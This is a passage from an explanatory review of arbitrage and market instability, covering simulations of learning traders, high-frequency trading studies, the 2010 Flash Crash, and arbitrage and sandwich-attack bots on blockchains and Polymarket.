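In all these simulations, economists chose the trading rules, so the instability might come from their choices. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, looked at learning more generally. They simulated two players who each had 50 possible moves, and drew the payoffs for every pair of moves at random. Each player gives every move a score and chooses between moves with the same formula that Brock and Hommes used, with the scores in place of profits. After each round,

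new score = (1 − α) × old score + payoff,

where the payoff is what the move would have earned on average against the opponent's current mixture of moves, and α is the rate of forgetting. If a move earns the same amount every time, its score settles at that amount divided by α. A player who forgets 1% per round therefore ends up reacting to a lasting advantage 100 times as strongly as one who remembers only the latest round. Long memory has much the same effect as a high intensity of choice, and what matters for stability is the ratio of α to β.

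The players' choices usually settled down if players forgot quickly and one player's gain was nearly always the other's loss. If the two players' payoffs were unrelated and their memories were long, their choices usually cycled or became chaotic. In the most complicated cases, a player would almost never use a certain move for a long time, then suddenly use it almost every time. The players' combined payoffs alternated between calm periods and bursts of large changes, as prices do in financial markets.

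A cleverer player could perhaps learn to predict this if the pattern is a simple cycle. But the more complicated the chaos, the more data the player would need, and the amount soon becomes impossible to collect. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games cannot be learned by any method that relies on past data. A follow-up, *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016), found that learning becomes less likely to settle as the number of players rises.

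It is unclear how far this applies to arbitrage. Payoffs in a market are not random, because buying reliably raises the price and closing a gap reliably reduces the profit left in it. People in Huck and colleagues' experiment also came close to equilibrium when a simple theory predicted wild swings. Galla and Farmer reply that the memory and intensity of choice measured in laboratory games may put people near or inside the chaotic region. But most of those games offered only a few moves, so they are a poor guide to how people behave when they have thousands.

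### Jumps in a market with no patterns left

Successful learning can also lead to instability. *An Inherent Instability of Efficient Markets* (Patzelt and Pawelzik, 2013) simulates a market with 1,024 trading strategies and 512 possible situations. Each strategy is a randomly drawn list of whether to buy or sell in each situation. The lists never change, but the market as a whole learns because successful strategies become richer and so place larger orders. The most successful strategies are usually those that trade against the majority, and their trades reduce predictable price changes.

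In one version, the situation represents news from outside, and all 512 possibilities are equally likely. Price changes shrink until only small, normally distributed ones remain, as theories of efficient markets suggest. In the other version, the situation is the pattern of the last nine rises and falls in the price, which also has 512 possibilities. The average price change shrinks here too, but the rare extreme changes hardly shrink. The resulting price changes closely resemble daily changes in the Dow Jones index since 1900, including how large changes cluster together.

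The difference arises because some situations occur much more often than others in a market that reacts to its own history. Wealth moves between strategies until buying and selling balance in the common situations. They have not been balanced this way in situations that have not occurred for a long time, so when a small accidental price movement leads to one, most of the money may be on the same side. Patzelt and Pawelzik found that the longer a situation had been absent, the larger the price change it caused. They found the same link with outside news when some kinds of news were much rarer than others. Among versions of the market that reacts to its own history, those in which trading reduced typical price changes the most also had the most extreme rare ones.

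The jumps in this model come from removing predictable patterns very thoroughly, whereas prices in Brock and Hommes's model crash after traders have let a mismatch grow. The comparison with real markets is limited because the simulated asset has no fundamental value, so nobody can recognise a jump as a mistake and trade against it. Real traders can also use what they know about common situations to judge a rare one, unlike the simulated traders, who follow fixed lists. Patzelt and Pawelzik think their mechanism is one of the main causes of large jumps in real prices, but confirming this would require identifying in advance the situations that produce them.

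### Can these models fit anything?

A common objection is that people can be irrational in endless ways, so a modeller can always find some set of rules that reproduces the data. Hommes and Wagener accept that this is an important problem. It is serious for the models in this section, because switching between rules, borrowed money, learning that never settles and the removal of predictable patterns can each produce the bursts of volatility seen in real markets. A simulation that reproduces these bursts is therefore weak evidence for its own explanation.

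Hommes and Wagener let trading rules survive only if they are profitable. They report a model with two rules, fitted to the S&P 500 and earlier American share prices from 1871 to 2003. Traders using the first rule expect a fifth of any gap between price and fundamental value to disappear within a year, while those using the second expect the gap to grow by almost 10%. In the fitted model, most traders had moved to the second rule by the late 1990s, after it had done better for six years in a row.

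The model fits somewhat better than one in which the average rule never changes, which suggests that some kind of switching occurred. But the estimated speed of switching, 7.5 with a standard error of 4.9, was not clearly different from zero. Hommes and Wagener explain that this number is hard to estimate because large changes in it barely affect how many traders use each rule. That is a reasonable defence of the fit, but it does not show whether real traders switch fast enough to cause cycles or chaos.

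Better statistical methods may narrow the range. *Bayesian Estimation of Economic Simulation Models using Neural Networks* (2019) and *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models* (2026) develop systematic ways to choose a simulation's parameters and test them on Brock and Hommes's model. Laboratory markets provide a separate check on the rules. Hommes and Wagener cite a 1988 experiment in which bubbles formed even though participants had enough information to calculate the asset's value.

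Thurner and colleagues answer the objection with a testable prediction that fat tails and clustered volatility should rise and fall with leverage in the market. The 2026 order-book simulation casts doubt on the prediction about clustering, but only records of real borrowing and prices could settle the question.

Mohl, Li and colleagues (2025), in *JaxMARL-HFT*, suggest replacing fixed rules with programs that learn to trade, which leaves the modeller fewer parameters to set. However, their programs beat standard benchmarks only when the researchers carefully designed the rewards and permitted actions, so the modeller still has some choices to make.

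## High-speed arbitrage in stock and currency markets, 2005 to 2022

Economists need records that distinguish computers' trades from people's to study how trading programs behave in real markets rather than in simulations. A few trading platforms began to supply such records in the 2000s. The programs in these records mostly followed rules that people had written, and their main advantage was speed. High-frequency trading firms ran the fastest ones, buying and selling within seconds and holding little overnight.

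### Currency triangles

Three exchange rates connect the dollar, the euro and the yen, and any two of them determine what the third should be. If a euro costs either $1.25 or 150 yen, a dollar should cost 120 yen. Suppose it costs only 119.988 yen. Through triangular arbitrage, a trader can turn $1 million into 800,000 euros, the euros into 120 million yen, and the yen into $1,000,100. The $100 profit is one basis point, or a hundredth of one per cent, of the starting amount.

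Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2014), in *Rise of the Machines*, looked for such mismatches on EBS, the main platform where banks traded these currencies with each other. Computers began trading there in 2003. By the end of 2007 they took part in nearly 60% of euro–dollar and dollar–yen trading and about 80% of euro–yen trading. The researchers checked second by second whether a round trip in either direction would have made money at the prices on offer.

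| Share of the time with a profitable round trip | 2003–2004 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Any profit | 3% | 1.5% |
| At least one basis point | 0.5% | 0.03% |

Computer trading may remove mismatches, but it also increases when mismatches appear, so the two trends alone are weak evidence that one caused the other. To separate the two effects, Chaboud and colleagues relied on computer activity varying much more in the second half of the period than in the first. They also controlled for trading volume, volatility, the time of day and long-term trends. The method assumes that a given amount of computer trading had the same effect on mismatches throughout the period, which they thought reasonable but not trivial.

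A typical minute contained one or two seconds with a price mismatch. An ordinary increase in computers' share of trading reduced this by about 0.2 seconds. Computers did this mainly by trading at prices that others, mostly people, had posted.

The same records provide an indirect test of whether programs trade alike. Two programs that both want to buy euros can't trade with each other, so programs with similar strategies should trade with each other less often than they would by chance. Suppose computers post 40% of the prices that people trade on and also initiate 40% of trades.

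| Who posted the price, and who took it | Random matching | Computers trade alike |
|---|---|---|
| Person, person | 36% | 28% |
| Computer, person | 24% | 32% |
| Person, computer | 24% | 32% |
| Computer, computer | 16% | 8% |

Under random matching, computers take prices from people and from other computers in a ratio of 24 to 16, and people take prices from other people and from computers in a ratio of 36 to 24. Both ratios are 1.5, so dividing the first by the second gives 1. The same calculation for the last column gives about 4.6. In the real market, the figure was above 1 on more than 95% of days, and it was highest for euro–yen, where triangular arbitrage made up much of the trading. People trading alike could produce the same result, but there were more people than computers, and they probably had more varied reasons to trade.

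On EBS, a typical increase in how similarly the computers traded removed about 1.5 seconds of mismatch a minute, far more than an increase in their share of trading did. This is the opposite of the two-venue example, in which programs that all trade the same mismatch at once can push prices past each other. EBS probably differed because it filled orders one at a time at stated prices, so a program that arrived late found the profit gone. Traders could also tell from prices when to stop, which Stein had identified as the feature that makes crowding fairly harmless.

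Chaboud and colleagues also tested for temporary price swings by measuring how well one five-second price change predicted the next. Between 2003 and 2007 the average correlation, ignoring its sign, fell from 0.3 to 0.03 for euro–yen and from 0.14 to 0.04 for dollar–yen. It hardly changed for euro–dollar, the most heavily traded pair. This improvement came mostly from computers that posted prices and updated them quickly. Computers trading alike had no clear effect on these swings, and the published version concludes that such trading did not damage the market, "at least not on average". The records stop in December 2007, before the worst of the financial crisis, so they include few of the days when an average would be most misleading.

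Mahmoodzadeh and Tseng (2019), in *Spot Arbitrage in FX Market and Algorithmic Trading*, agree that triangular mismatches became rarer but explain the decline differently. They argue that competition between programs to post the best price creates some mismatches by accident but makes others less likely to arise. If they are right, arbitrageurs contributed less to the decline than Chaboud and colleagues thought.

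### Half a cent for a second

Share markets allow a more direct test of Friedman's idea that profitable traders push prices in the right direction. *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2014) uses Nasdaq records of trades in the shares of 120 American companies in 2008 and 2009, a period that includes the worst of the financial crisis. The records show whether the buyer or seller in each trade was one of 26 high-frequency firms.

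Their model splits the price in each second, p, into a lasting part, m, and a temporary error, s:

pₜ = mₜ + sₜ
mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + κx̃ₜ + μₜ
sₜ = φsₜ₋₁ + ψxₜ + υₜ

Here x is the fast firms' purchases minus their sales, x̃ is the part of x that earlier trading didn't predict, φ is the fraction of an error that remains one second later, and μ and υ are all other influences. If κ is positive, the fast firms buy when the share's lasting value is rising. If ψ is negative, they buy when its price is temporarily too low.

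| Size of company | Fast firms' share of trading | κ (basis points per $10,000) | ψ (basis points per $10,000) | Fast firms' daily revenue per company, after exchange fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 42% | +0.21 | −0.01 | $6,651 |
| Medium | 28% | +5.16 | −2.08 | $174 |
| Small | 18% | Unclear | Unclear | $30 |

In the shares of large and medium companies, the fast firms profited by trading with the news and against pricing errors. Brogaard and colleagues found the same on the most volatile days. The benefit came from orders that accepted prices other traders had posted. The fast firms' own standing offers had the opposite effect, because better-informed traders traded against them, but this effect was smaller.

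The errors were very small, though. In large companies they were typically about 0.9 basis points, or half a cent on a $57 share, and about half of any error disappeared within a second. The fast firms could predict prices only three or four seconds ahead. Their trading makes the price at a given moment slightly more accurate, but this does not show that share prices reflect what companies are worth. A market could correct every half-cent error and still have an internet bubble that grew for years.

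The study also could not observe what other traders would have done without the fast firms. Slower market makers might have corrected the same errors a little later. The sample did not include large banks that combine fast trading with other business.

Fast firms' standing offers seem to have become more important since then. According to later research described in an Imperial College London seminar announcement, high-frequency traders account for 60–80% of the process by which information enters prices, mainly through these offers.

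### When closing a gap hurts the market maker

When an asset sells for $100 in venue A and $101 in venue B, the gap may exist because someone in a hurry has just bought a lot in B, pushing the price up without any news. In that case, an arbitrageur who buys in A and sells in B helps the market makers in B, who have sold more than they wanted to and need to buy some back.

But perhaps good news has raised the asset's value to $101, and only the price in B has risen so far. The market makers in A still offer to sell at $100. An arbitrageur who buys from them closes the same gap, but the market makers lose about $1 on every unit they sell.

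Foucault, Kozhan and Tham (2017), in *Toxic Arbitrage*, call an arbitrage opportunity toxic when it arises because news moved one price before the other. Toxic and non-toxic opportunities look identical when they appear, so the researchers classified each one by whether the price that moved first later went back. If it did, it had probably moved under temporary pressure, and if it stayed, it had probably moved on news.

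Market makers widen their spreads to cover such losses, and a short calculation shows by how much. Let s be half the spread, which the market maker earns on an ordinary trade. Let J be the size of the price jump when news arrives. A market maker who fails to cancel an old offer in time loses J − s. If a fraction q of all trades are of this kind, the market maker breaks even when (1 − q)s = q(J − s), which simplifies to

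s = qJ.

If jumps are 10 cents, s is half a cent when q is 5% and one cent when q is 10%. Both q and the spread rise when more mismatches come from news, or when arbitrageurs become faster relative to market makers.

Foucault and colleagues tested both predictions on triangular arbitrage between the dollar, the pound and the euro in 2003 and 2004. Trading was more expensive on days when a larger fraction of the mismatches were toxic, and on days when arbitrageurs were relatively faster. They concluded that fast arbitrage makes prices more efficient but reduces liquidity.

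This fits what Chaboud and colleagues found in a similar market. Computers removed triangular mismatches by taking prices that people had been too slow to change, so prices were consistent more often and the slow traders lost money. But a program that posts prices can also use speed to cancel an old price before anybody takes it, which lowers q. The spread therefore depends on how much faster the arbitrageurs are than the market makers, and making every program faster has no obvious effect on it.

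### The race for old prices

In latency arbitrage, traders compete to trade on old prices before new information arrives from another market. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* explains why the opportunity never goes away. The Chicago futures contract and the New York fund that follow the same share index move almost perfectly together over an hour, but their movements over a millisecond are barely related because one always moves first. In the 2015 version of the paper, Budish, Cramton and Shim estimated that arbitrage between this pair alone was worth about $75 million a year.

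Ordinary exchange data record completed trades and cancelled offers, so they show who won a race but not who lost it or even whether there was one. Aquilina and colleagues instead used every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies on 43 days in 2015. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* explains that these 2.2 billion messages included failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel.

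Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they accounted for about a fifth of all trading. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of both wins and losses. The average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which the price can change). Aquilina and colleagues estimated that, together, the races work like a tax of about 0.5 basis points on trading, or 50 cents on every $10,000.

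"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" also estimates that latency arbitrage is worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. This is much less certain than the London figures, because it extrapolates from 43 days on one exchange to markets with different rules and traders. It is hard to see how society benefits from this arbitrage when the market maker would have corrected the old price a few millionths of a second later anyway.

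Elaine Wah and Michael Wellman simulated trading to test whether latency arbitrage also keeps assets from the traders who value them most. Their 2013 model has one security and two exchanges. Ordinary traders see the best price in the market only after a delay, so their orders sometimes go to the exchange with the worse price, while an arbitrageur sees both exchanges without delay. When a buyer on one exchange offers more than a seller on the other is asking, the arbitrageur buys from the seller, sells to the buyer and keeps the difference.

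The simulated traders gained less in total when the arbitrageur was present, even though its trades connected buyers and sellers who could not find each other. This can happen, for example, when an immediate trade between a buyer and a seller with little to gain uses up offers that traders with more to gain would have accepted a moment later. Wah (2013) described the effect as "significantly detrimental to overall market efficiency", meaning the total gains from trade, not how informative prices are.

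Duffin and Cartlidge later took up the same model. Its ordinary traders follow almost random rules, and real ones might adapt to the arbitrageur. Wah and Wellman partly dealt with this in *Latency arbitrage in fragmented markets*, where they simulated many combinations of strategies and looked for ones that no trader would want to change. The arbitrageur still reduced both total gains and liquidity. (They favoured holding auctions at regular intervals instead of trading continuously, as Budish, Cramton and Shim did.)

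### From funds to the shares they hold

In both cases so far, arbitrage brings prices closer to what the asset is worth, but it can also spread a wrong price. Suppose investors rush to buy an exchange-traded fund for no good reason, and its price rises from $100 to $101 while the basket of stocks it holds is still correctly priced at $100. Arbitrageurs sell the fund and buy the basket until both cost $100.50. The fund's price is now more accurate, but the basket's price is wrong too.

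Ben-David, Franzoni and Moussawi (2018), in *Do ETFs Increase Volatility?*, tested whether this happens to real shares. Shares that funds own more of might be more volatile only because funds happen to hold volatile companies, so the researchers used changes in the membership of share indexes. When a company moves from one index to another, funds that follow the indexes have to buy or sell its shares, even though the move reveals little about its business.

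Shares with higher fund ownership were significantly more volatile. Their price changes were also more likely to reverse, which suggests that some of the extra volatility was noise, because price changes that came purely from faster reactions to news would not reverse. In a 2014 version of the study, a one standard deviation increase in fund ownership was associated with 16% higher daily volatility. The effect was strongest in shares that were cheap to trade and to borrow for short selling. Arbitrage is easiest in these shares, so this is good evidence that it carries noise from the fund to the shares.

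Shares with high fund ownership also earned up to 56 basis points a month more than others. Ben-David and colleagues interpret the extra return as compensation to investors for a risk they cannot remove by owning many different shares.

The same kind of trading therefore narrows the price gaps between funds and their baskets but makes individual shares in those baskets more volatile. A regulator who measured only the price gaps would judge the market healthy and miss the added volatility.

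### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The most dramatic case since 1987 of trouble spreading between a futures contract and shares came on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. Investors were already worried about Greek government debt. By 2.30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%, and traders had withdrawn more than half of the standing offers to buy the E-mini, the Chicago futures contract on the S&P 500.

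The report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, summarised in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), describes two separate collapses in liquidity, the first in the E-mini and the second in individual shares.

- **2.32 p.m.** A mutual fund company starts selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in its shares. Its program aims to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
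- **2.32 to 2.41.** High-frequency firms and other futures traders buy the contracts. So do arbitrageurs, who at the same time sell individual shares or SPY, the large New York fund that follows the same index.
- **2.41 to 2.45.** The high-frequency firms have built up about 3,300 contracts and now sell 2,000 of them. The E-mini and SPY each fall by about 3% in four minutes.
- **2.45 and 13 seconds.** Over the next 14 seconds, high-frequency firms trade more than 27,000 contracts, often with each other, but end up with only about 200 more than they started with. The E-mini falls another 1.7%.
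- **2.45 and 28 seconds.** The Chicago exchange automatically stops trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumes, the price steadies and begins to recover.
- **2.45 to 3.00.** Many market makers in individual shares have paused their programs because prices are moving so strangely. Some shares trade for a cent and others for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2.40, and the exchanges later cancel them.

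During the flash crash, the Dow fell by nearly 1,000 points before ending the day 348 points lower. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that officials had already singled out one firm in their preliminary inquiry, from about 250 that traded the E-mini that hour, because all its trades between 2.32 and 2.51 were sales.

The seller's program was flawed because it used heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more contracts. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it tried to sell 9,000 in the next, even if much of that volume came from fast firms trading the same contracts back and forth. It sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. According to the official report, the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many, using a mixture of people and programs that took price into account.

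*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) used records that identified who made each E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. It found that the most active high-frequency traders behaved the same way during the crash as they had on ordinary days, so they did not cause it by suddenly changing their behaviour. This is not very reassuring, because firms that hold a few thousand contracts for a short time can easily serve a normal flow of buyers and sellers but can do little for someone who wants to sell 75,000 at once and needs buyers who will keep the contracts.

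### Too much arbitrage or too little

The official report describes arbitrageurs spreading the fall from Chicago to New York, which suggests that weaker links between markets might make them safer. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen conclude almost the opposite in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019). They argue that arbitrage between the markets broke down, so the large seller had to rely on buyers in the E-mini alone.

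Suppose an asset costs $100 in both venues of the running example, each unit traded moves the price by one cent, and somebody sells 600 units in venue A, one after another. The price there falls steadily by $6, so the average loss per unit is about $3, half the total fall.

| | Price in A | Price in B | Seller's loss from the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arbitrage | $94.00 | $100.00 | $1,800 |
| Arbitrage, both venues equally liquid | $97.00 | $97.00 | $900 |
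| Arbitrage, B a third as liquid | $95.50 | $95.50 | $1,350 |

In the second row, arbitrageurs buy 300 units in A and sell 300 in B. This halves the seller's loss, but people in B, who had nothing to do with the sale, see their asset fall by 3%. The third row assumes that each trade in B moves the price by three cents. Arbitrageurs can then move only 150 units, so the seller's loss shrinks by less and the price in B falls further.

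Arbitrage always makes the largest fall smaller but causes more markets to fall, so whether it counts as stabilising depends on which price one watches. If B has almost no standing orders left, linking it to A brings very little benefit and could cause a collapse in B.

The timing supports Menkveld and Yueshen's explanation. They write in INSEAD Knowledge that price differences between markets were already widening and lasting longer before the main fall. The seller sold most of the 75,000 contracts in the minutes after the link failed. Once arbitrage resumed, the E-mini still recovered more slowly than SPY, as one would expect if the selling pressure had been confined to Chicago. In October 1987, index arbitrageurs also withdrew, and futures fell far below the shares.

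Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. Arbitrageurs may have withdrawn because prices had become too erratic to trust, in which case the erratic prices partly caused the breakdown. Nobody outside the firms involved has seen the rules their programs followed, and researchers have only one such afternoon to study.

The two accounts mostly concern different minutes, so they can both be right. Until about 2.44 arbitrageurs were sharing the sale between two markets, and without them the E-mini would probably have fallen sooner. When they stopped, the remaining contracts hit a market with hardly any buyers. By then many market makers in shares had stopped as well, which closed off the other end of the trade. What failed was the supply of people and programs willing to own the assets, and arbitrage can only move that supply from one market to another. (American regulators responded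 with trading halts for single shares, which then got in the way of fund arbitrage on 24 August 2015.)

### Spikes too fast for people to see

In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) searched share prices for crashes and spikes much shorter than the Flash Crash. They counted a crash when the price ticked down at least ten times in a row and fell by more than 0.8% within a second and a half, and a spike when it rose in the same way. Gizmodo reports that they found 18,520 crashes and spikes between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 every trading day.

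The events became more numerous as their duration fell below human reaction time. Johnson and colleagues took this as a sign that only machines trade at such speeds and that the market then works differently. They also found that the events became more frequent around the 2008 financial crisis, though a market that is volatile for other reasons would probably produce more of them too.

Their explanation is that programs acting within a fraction of a second have time for only simple strategies, so many are likely to crowd into the same one. Neil Johnson described the result in *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013) as a "cyber mob" that attacks one part of the market. The blind traders in the two-venue example overshoot in the same way, and the researchers' mathematical model can reproduce this overshoot.

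But one trader can produce the same pattern. Suppose a share costs $20 and an exchange has offers of 100 shares at each one-cent step. A single order for 2,000 shares would use up 20 steps and raise the price by 19 cents, or 0.95%, in 19 consecutive upward ticks. That rise would meet the definition of a spike even if no other program reacted to the order.

American rules make such orders easier to send. Normally an exchange may not fill an order at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere. A trader can avoid the delay of this check by sending an intermarket sweep order, which makes the trader responsible for trading at the best prices on other exchanges. The rules protect only the best price on each exchange, so the order can then be filled at much worse prices while better second-best offers elsewhere go unused.

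In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), Golub, Keane and Poon examined every such event in the four most volatile months between 2006 and 2011. They blamed these rules and the division of trading among many exchanges, and in particular the aggressive use of sweep orders. They also found that the crashes damaged liquidity, so a single badly executed order can still harm other traders.

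If they are right, most of the 18,520 events provide little evidence about how programs react to one another, and better rules for large orders would prevent many of them. Johnson and colleagues could still be right about some of the events. Prices look much the same whether one program sent a large order or twenty programs sent small ones within the same few milliseconds, so telling the two cases apart requires records of who sent each order.

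## Arbitrage bots on blockchains and prediction markets, 2019 to 2026

Public blockchains publish records of arbitrage trades. A blockchain is a ledger, copied across many computers, that adds transactions in batches called blocks. Anyone can look up which account corrected a price mismatch, what it earned and what fee it paid, and often which attempts failed. Bots make most arbitrage trades. The main limitation of these records is that one owner can run many accounts.

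### A market maker that is a formula

Many exchanges on blockchains use an automated market maker instead of an order book. This is a program that holds a pool of two assets and sets the price between them by formula. Members of the public, known as liquidity providers, deposit the assets and share the trading fees. In the simplest common design, the constant-product pool, the product of the two asset amounts stays the same after every trade, apart from fees.

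Suppose a pool holds 100 coins and $200,000, so the product is 20 million and a coin costs $2,000. The price on other exchanges then rises to $2,200. The pool's price stays at $2,000 until somebody trades, so a bot buys coins from it until the two prices match. If the pool then holds x coins and y dollars, xy = 20,000,000 and y/x = 2,200, which gives

x = √(20,000,000/2,200) ≈ 95.35 and y ≈ 209,762.

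The bot has paid about $9,762 for about 4.65 coins. It sells them elsewhere for $10,238 and earns about $476 before fees.

The lone arbitrageur in the two-venue example closed only half the price gap, because every unit there filled at the final price. The pool sells each fraction of a coin at the price of that moment, so this bot gains by continuing until the prices are equal. If the pool charges a 0.3% fee, the bot stops slightly earlier, when the pool's price reaches about $2,193, and earns $448.

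The bot's profit comes from the liquidity providers. If they had kept their coins and dollars, they would now have $420,000, but the pool is worth only $419,524. *Partially Active Automated Market Makers* (2026) restates a general formula for this loss, which Milionis and colleagues derived in 2022. If bots correct a constant-product pool continuously and there are no fees, the liquidity providers lose, per unit of time,

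(σ²/8) × the value of the pool,

where σ is the volatility of the price. If σ is 5% a day, a $400,000 pool loses $125 a day, or about 11% a year, and doubling the volatility quadruples the loss. At a fee of 0.3%, other customers would have to trade about $42,000 a day to make up for it. In practice they often trade too little. *Not All LPs Are Equal* (2026) cites research by Fritsch and Canidio on the largest pools of Uniswap, a leading exchange of this type, in which losses to arbitrage exceeded fee income in many pools. This is the same cost that Foucault and colleagues called toxic arbitrage, except that a human market maker can cancel an old price and the formula cannot.

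### Trades that cancel themselves

*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) gave the first detailed account of these bots. A bot can put a purchase and a sale into a single transaction that cancels both if either fails or if the result is a loss. This is called atomic execution, and it prevents the bot from buying an asset it then can't sell. It requires both trades to take place on the same blockchain. A bot that buys from a pool on a blockchain and sells on an ordinary exchange can still make the purchase conditional on the pool's price, but the sale remains risky.

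Suppose four bots see the pool at $2,000 and each orders $9,762 worth of coins.

| Orders processed | Pool's price if every order goes through | Pool's price if unprofitable orders cancel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,200 | $2,200 |
| 2 | $2,410 | $2,200 |
| 3 | $2,629 | $2,200 |
| 4 | $2,857 | $2,200 |

The middle column shows the same overshoot that the blind traders caused in the running example. The overshoot disappears in the last column, even though the bots still know nothing about each other. The number of rivals, which mattered so much in Stein's model, no longer affects the price. But the condition only compares two prices, so both can still be wrong.

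The bots now compete to trade first. In 2018 anyone could see the transactions waiting to enter Ethereum, the largest blockchain for programs of this kind. The miners who assembled its blocks usually put the transactions with the highest fees first. That November, somebody offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, probably because of a typo. A bot could earn about $267 by buying the token from another trader on the same exchange and reselling it to this buyer. Two bots made 85 bids for priority in less than 14 seconds, in what Daian and colleagues call a priority gas auction. The winner paid a fee of about $5. The loser's trade was cancelled automatically, but the miner still charged about $1.50 for processing it.

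Daian and colleagues found 138,948 trades that made a guaranteed profit in this way. Most opportunities attracted only one bot, and the winning bot typically kept 65% of the revenue. Even when several bots competed, the winner usually kept most of the money, and Daian and colleagues suspected tacit collusion, in which the bots cooperate without any agreement. The evidence for this is limited, partly because the profit figures leave out the fees that bots paid for failed attempts. Competition did hurt a bot that the researchers ran themselves in 2017. They expected it to earn about $2,500 a day, but rivals soon outcompeted it after the researchers published a description of the method.

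### Who ends up with the money

Specialist firms called block builders now assemble most Ethereum blocks, and arbitrageurs pay them for an early position in the block. In *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025) estimate that 19 arbitrageurs earned $233.8 million in revenue from 7.2 million trades between on-chain pools and ordinary crypto exchanges from August 2023 to March 2025. That is about 10 cents for every $100 traded. Judging by their figures, the arbitrageurs passed about three-fifths of the revenue to block builders. The three largest arbitrageurs took 73% of the revenue over the whole period and about 90% by early 2025. Two of the three have close ties to a builder, so some of the payments may stay within one business.

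Here a single trade can close the gap, and competition mainly transfers the arbitrageurs' profit to whoever decides the order of trades, whereas in the two-venue example it reduced their profit by narrowing the gap. The dollar figures are upper estimates, because Wu and colleagues could not see the sales on ordinary exchanges and valued them at the midpoint between the buying and selling prices. Schlegel (2025) points out in *Arbitrage with bounded liquidity* that arbitrageurs cannot trade unlimited amounts at that price.

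Competition takes a different form on rollups, cheaper networks that process transactions separately and record the results on Ethereum. Pending transactions there are hidden, and after an upgrade in March 2024 a transaction cost less than a cent. Gogol, Schneider and Tessone (2025), in *First-Spammed, First-Served*, found that the share of failed transactions rose from about 5% to more than 10% after the upgrade, compared with about 1% on Ethereum itself. Four-fifths of the failures were attempted trades. Bots sent the same trade many times in the hope that one copy would arrive first, and rarely bid for priority.

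In *To Wait or To Probe*, Wu and Öz (2026) counted 21.4 million successful arbitrage trades and 986 million failed attempts on Base, a single rollup, between June 2025 and February 2026.

| How the bot looks for a trade | Successful trades | Failed attempts | Failures per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trade before sending it | 7.7 million | 23.6 million | 3 |
| Sends a chosen trade that first checks current prices | 8.8 million | 27.6 million | 3 |
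| Sends a transaction that searches many pools | 4.9 million | 934.3 million | 192 |

The failed attempts do not move prices, but the searching bots used about a fifth of Base's computing capacity. *There Will Be Spam* (Pahari, Messias and Torres, 2026) found that bots that search speculatively on Base and Optimism, a similar network, lose money on average after counting the cost of failed attempts.

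Friedman would have expected such bots to disappear, and many do. In July 2025 Base began ordering transactions in slices of a fifth of a second instead of two-second blocks, which put bulky searching transactions at a disadvantage. Wu and Öz compared the four weeks on either side of the change. Of the searching bots active before it, 741 had gone and 37 remained, while 120 new ones had arrived. The number of bots was already falling, so the change can't explain all of the decline, and some owners may have switched to new accounts. Still, losing traders left within weeks, whereas Scholl and colleagues' simulated funds could take centuries to settle.

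### Trades that exploit other users

In a sandwich attack, a bot profits from a mismatch that it creates itself. Suppose a user is about to spend $10,000 in the original pool, which would buy 4.76 coins. A bot that learns of the order spends $10,000 first and raises the price. The user then gets only 4.33 coins and raises the price further, and the bot sells its coins back to the pool for about $10,950. Users can limit how far the bot can push the price by setting a minimum number of coins they will accept.

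Keeping an order out of public view is another defence against the attack, but it sometimes fails. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) identified 2,932 attacks on privately submitted Ethereum transactions in November and December 2024. The victims lost about $409,000 and the attackers made about $294,000. *No Place to Hide* (2026) found 30,607 attacks of this kind by seven bots, and concluded from the bots' code and history that a single operator controlled all of these apparent competitors, replacing its software from time to time.

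Counts of sandwich attacks can also be too high. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) found that most trade sequences that look like sandwiches on rollups earn about zero and are probably coincidences.

### Mismatched odds on Polymarket

On a prediction market, people trade shares in the outcome of an event. A YES share pays $1 if the outcome happens, and a NO share pays $1 if it doesn't. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025) looked for arbitrage on Polymarket, the largest blockchain-based prediction market. They studied markets that ended between April 2024 and April 2025.

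They distinguish two kinds of mismatch. The first occurs within a market. If YES shares in an election's only three possible winners cost 30, 35 and 30 cents, a trader can buy one of each for 95 cents and be sure of receiving $1. The second occurs between markets whose outcomes are logically connected. A candidate who wins a state by at least five points must also win the state, so a YES share in the first outcome should never cost more than one in the second.

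The researchers looked for connected markets by asking a language model which combinations of outcomes were possible. Of the 46,360 pairs of markets it examined about the 2024 US elections, the model classed 1,576 as connected. Only 13 of these met the researchers' definition after an automatic check and a review by hand. The researchers then searched the trading records for accounts that had bought matching sets of shares close together in time.

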